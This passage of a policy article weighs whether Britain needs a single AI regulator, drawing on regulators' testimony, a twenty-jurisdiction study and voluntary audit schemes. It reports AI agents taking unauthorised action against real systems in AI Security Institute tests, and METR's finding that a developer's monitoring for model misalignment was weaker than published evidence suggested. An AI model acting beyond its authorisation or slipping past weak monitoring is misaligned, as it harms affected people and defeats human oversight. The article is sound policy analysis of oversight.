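Ofcom's position was very different. Andrew Breeze, its director for online safety technology policy, told the committee that keeping up with AI was hard but that Ofcom had the resources to do it. It employed about 100 technology experts and about 60 specialists in AI and machine learning. That is more than the EU AI Office's model evaluation unit had when the office's powers began. Moving those specialists to a central regulator would make Ofcom worse at its own job.

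The regulators' powers over developers also vary. The ICO can follow personal data through the whole supply chain, including model training, which gives it some legal power over developers that most sector supervisors lack. William Malcolm, one of its executive directors, said new powers would let it compel witnesses and make companies pay for technical reports by outsiders. But its remit is limited to personal data, and Malcolm accepted that there were "open questions around foundation models". Breeze said Ofcom could act only where companies use AI in its sectors. It had no powers over the models themselves, so it relied on the AI Security Institute for insight into them.

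Neither the ICO nor the equality commission can refuse approval for a new AI product. Breeze also said some chatbots and image generators did not fit squarely within Ofcom's online safety powers. More money would not solve either problem.

The regulators already coordinate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. It began with three members and now has four: Ofcom, the ICO, the FCA and the Competition and Markets Authority. They share expertise, advise companies whose products fall under several regulators, and hold joint events. Breeze thought four members was "about right" because a larger group would be harder to coordinate.

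That leaves out at least nine of the regulators with AI in their remit. The equality commission and the regulator of medicines and medical devices aren't members, although the forum has worked with the equality commission on fairness in AI. If the FCA learned that a model confused similar names in loan files, it would have no standing forum for warning the people who oversee that model's use in medical software. The law can also prevent regulators from sharing what they know. Computer Weekly reports that Elizabeth Denham, a former information commissioner, wanted legal gateways for sharing information so that technology companies could not play one regulator off against another.

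The regulators were more tentative than Computer Weekly's conclusion that they preferred a coordinating body to a single regulator. Breeze called the question "a very live debate" and said Ofcom would want any coordinating body to delegate matters within Ofcom's expertise. Stephenson said the government should first fund existing regulators properly, including for joint work, but accepted that some areas might need additional regulation. Nobody rejected a single regulator outright. All three bodies might lose work to one, so their preference for coordination is not surprising.

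Stephenson's own example shows where coordination would not be enough. The tax authority used AI to find parents claiming child benefit after leaving the country. In 63% of the cases, she said, the parent had not left permanently. Some had flown out and come home over the Irish land border, and others had never taken their flight. She considered health care well regulated but social security much less so. More money can help an existing supervisor do more, but no one supervises a benefits office the way an examiner supervises a bank.

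Politicians also disagree about whether Britain should have a single AI regulator. In a Lords debate on 4 June (Parallel Parliament, 2026), Lord Harper, a member of the previous Conservative government, opposed the idea. He wanted existing regulators to adopt common principles and balance them against their duties to support growth. Another speaker wanted to put such principles into law and have businesses appoint officers responsible for AI.

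### What twenty jurisdictions have tried

The British argument is mostly about what a regulator might do. The August 2026 study by Schwab and colleagues that picked out Singapore's health guidance gives some evidence of what governments have set up. It covers the EU as a whole and nineteen places without a frontier developer of their own, including Britain, Japan, Brazil and Kenya.

Five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and the websites of ministries and regulators. They looked for four kinds of provision: duties to assess large-scale risks, ways to evaluate models or check claims about them, bans and the means to detect breaches, and duties to report serious incidents. They read the original texts, not summaries or news reports. They recorded a provision as absent only after they had checked every type of source and shown the results to an outside expert.

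The search produced 101 instruments, meaning laws, guidance, strategies and proposals. Of these, 25 applied to a single sector.

| What Schwab and colleagues counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Provisions that are in binding law | 22% |
| Public bodies whose mandates are older than general-purpose AI | About four in five |
| AI-specific bodies with enforcement powers | 4 of 31 |
| Jurisdictions with at least one provision of all four kinds | 11 of 20 |
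| Jurisdictions with two or more provisions of every kind | 5 of 20 |
| Jurisdictions that legally require developers to have models evaluated | The EU only |

The results give some support to relying on sector supervisors, because rules for one sector usually have an existing supervisor who can enforce them. But these rules rarely reach the developer. Duties fall on deployers, buyers, online platforms and supervised firms, because the older laws already covered those companies. Similarly, bans restrict what somebody does with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do, so the authorities generally have to wait for misuse.

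The record of dedicated authorities is not encouraging either. Of the 31 AI bodies that governments have created, 27 cannot enforce anything. Almost all the bodies that evaluate models, including Britain's AI Security Institute, lack the power to act on what they find. Creating a new British body would therefore not guarantee the kind of regulator the two committees want unless Parliament also gave it powers.

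Hardly any strong AI regulators exist, so this does not show that they fail. The study covers material collected up to 30 July 2026, three days before the EU AI Office gained its power to fine developers. Nobody can yet say whether a regulator with such powers makes models safer.

No body combines incident reports across models, and the jurisdictions have no way to add up related incidents that are each too small to report. Of the gaps described in the study, this one most supports the case for a central body. Suppose a model misreads similar names in three hospitals, four insurers and five banks, and staff catch every error before it does serious harm. Each supervisor would see at most five minor mistakes, if it heard of them at all, while a central office would see twelve with the same cause. The office would need firms to be required to report smaller errors and to give the exact model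 version in every report, but it would not need the power to approve or halt models.

Britain can already learn about some AI incidents from voluntary reports. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported nineteen cases, across ten test runs, in which AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real systems or people. Two developers published similar accounts that month. But these reports came from testing, and a bank or hospital has less reason to disclose its own mistakes.

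The study has several limits. It is a working paper, and AI helped extract much of the material. It counts provisions in official documents, so it cannot show whether anyone follows or enforces them. The documents include national strategies and draft proposals, which never bind anyone and so lower the share of binding provisions. The sample leaves out the United States and China, where most frontier developers are. It also leaves out defence, court rulings and most voluntary commitments by companies.

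The study's biggest limit for sector supervisors is that it mostly excludes rules that neither mention general-purpose AI nor target its particular risks. This leaves out most of the technology-neutral rules that bank examiners can already use against a bad AI tool, so the study probably understates supervisors' power over deployers. It is a better guide to their power over developers, since few older laws give them any.

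### The government wants international agreement first

The prime minister, Andy Burnham, gave the committees a partial answer on 30 November 2026. The transcript, published by the business committee's chair in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), includes a warning that the AI Security Institute had sent Burnham the day before. The Institute believed, with great uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it.

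Burnham set out four principles. People should be able to control AI at every level and intervene when it goes wrong. Developers should disclose what they know about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts, possibly based inside the companies, should check how well developers manage those risks. Governments should help the public benefit from AI while keeping powerful models away from people who would misuse them.

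The second and third principles would fill several of the business committee's ten gaps, but Burnham offered them to start an international discussion, not as a bill. Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants members to agree on common safeguards. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain will seek this agreement before passing any dedicated law of its own. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported in October that the government was struggling to agree internally on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

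A sensible argument for this order is that the leading developers are foreign and would find it harder to avoid a rule shared by many large economies than a British one. Schwab and colleagues cite the analyst Anton Leicht, who argues that countries without frontier developers can do little to constrain them and should concentrate on how people use their models. That would mean relying mostly on sector supervisors.

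But international agreement may take a long time. Schwab and colleagues cite Chatham House researchers who think countries cannot coordinate meaningfully while private firms hold the information about what models can do and international bodies cannot enforce rules. These researchers expect coordination to become feasible only after a cross-border AI crisis. Schwab and colleagues argue that countries can close many gaps at home before they agree on which AI abilities to prohibit.

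Incident reporting is an obvious place to start. Britain could require its banks and hospitals to report AI failures to one office without the G20's agreement, and it could require the same of companies that sell models in Britain. Developers could comply without changing the models they sell elsewhere, which would keep their costs low but also limit what the rule could achieve. A rule requiring safer models would cost developers more, and they would have a stronger reason to resist it if Britain were the only country to impose it.

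### Who should check a developer's claims?

The United States is trying a voluntary alternative to a regulator. On 29 September 2026 AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before they know the standards.

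The accord is quicker than legislation and, unlike any British law, applies where most of the leading developers are based. But the companies hire the auditors, and an auditor who depends on a client for future work has a reason to be lenient. Banks also hire their own auditors, but bank supervisors can examine the same records and order changes. A voluntary accord does not by itself give any supervisor a right to read the AI auditors' findings, or require a company to act on them.

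A recent review of Anthropic shows how much the outcome can depend on access. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from acting on aims their developers did not intend. The evaluator METR reviewed that claim in October. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, and less because of the company's safeguards and training. METR called the evidence in Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

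METR had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of the report, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a bank supervisor who knew a great deal about AI would have formed too favourable an opinion of that monitoring from the published report alone. Byrne probably had this review in mind when he told Burnham that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's evidence. Byrne also asked whether developers would accept the four principles, and Burnham replied that some people in the industry, worried by the speed of progress, had themselves said intervention was needed.

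Anthropic deserves some credit for letting METR see material that made the company look worse. A developer with more to hide could legally refuse under a voluntary system, which is the best argument for the business committee's legal right of access. One reason to give that right to a single body is that every additional regulator holding details of a developer's weak points is another place from which they could leak. That body could read the evidence in full and tell the FCA or a hospital regulator what it means for their firms, if the law let it share its conclusions.
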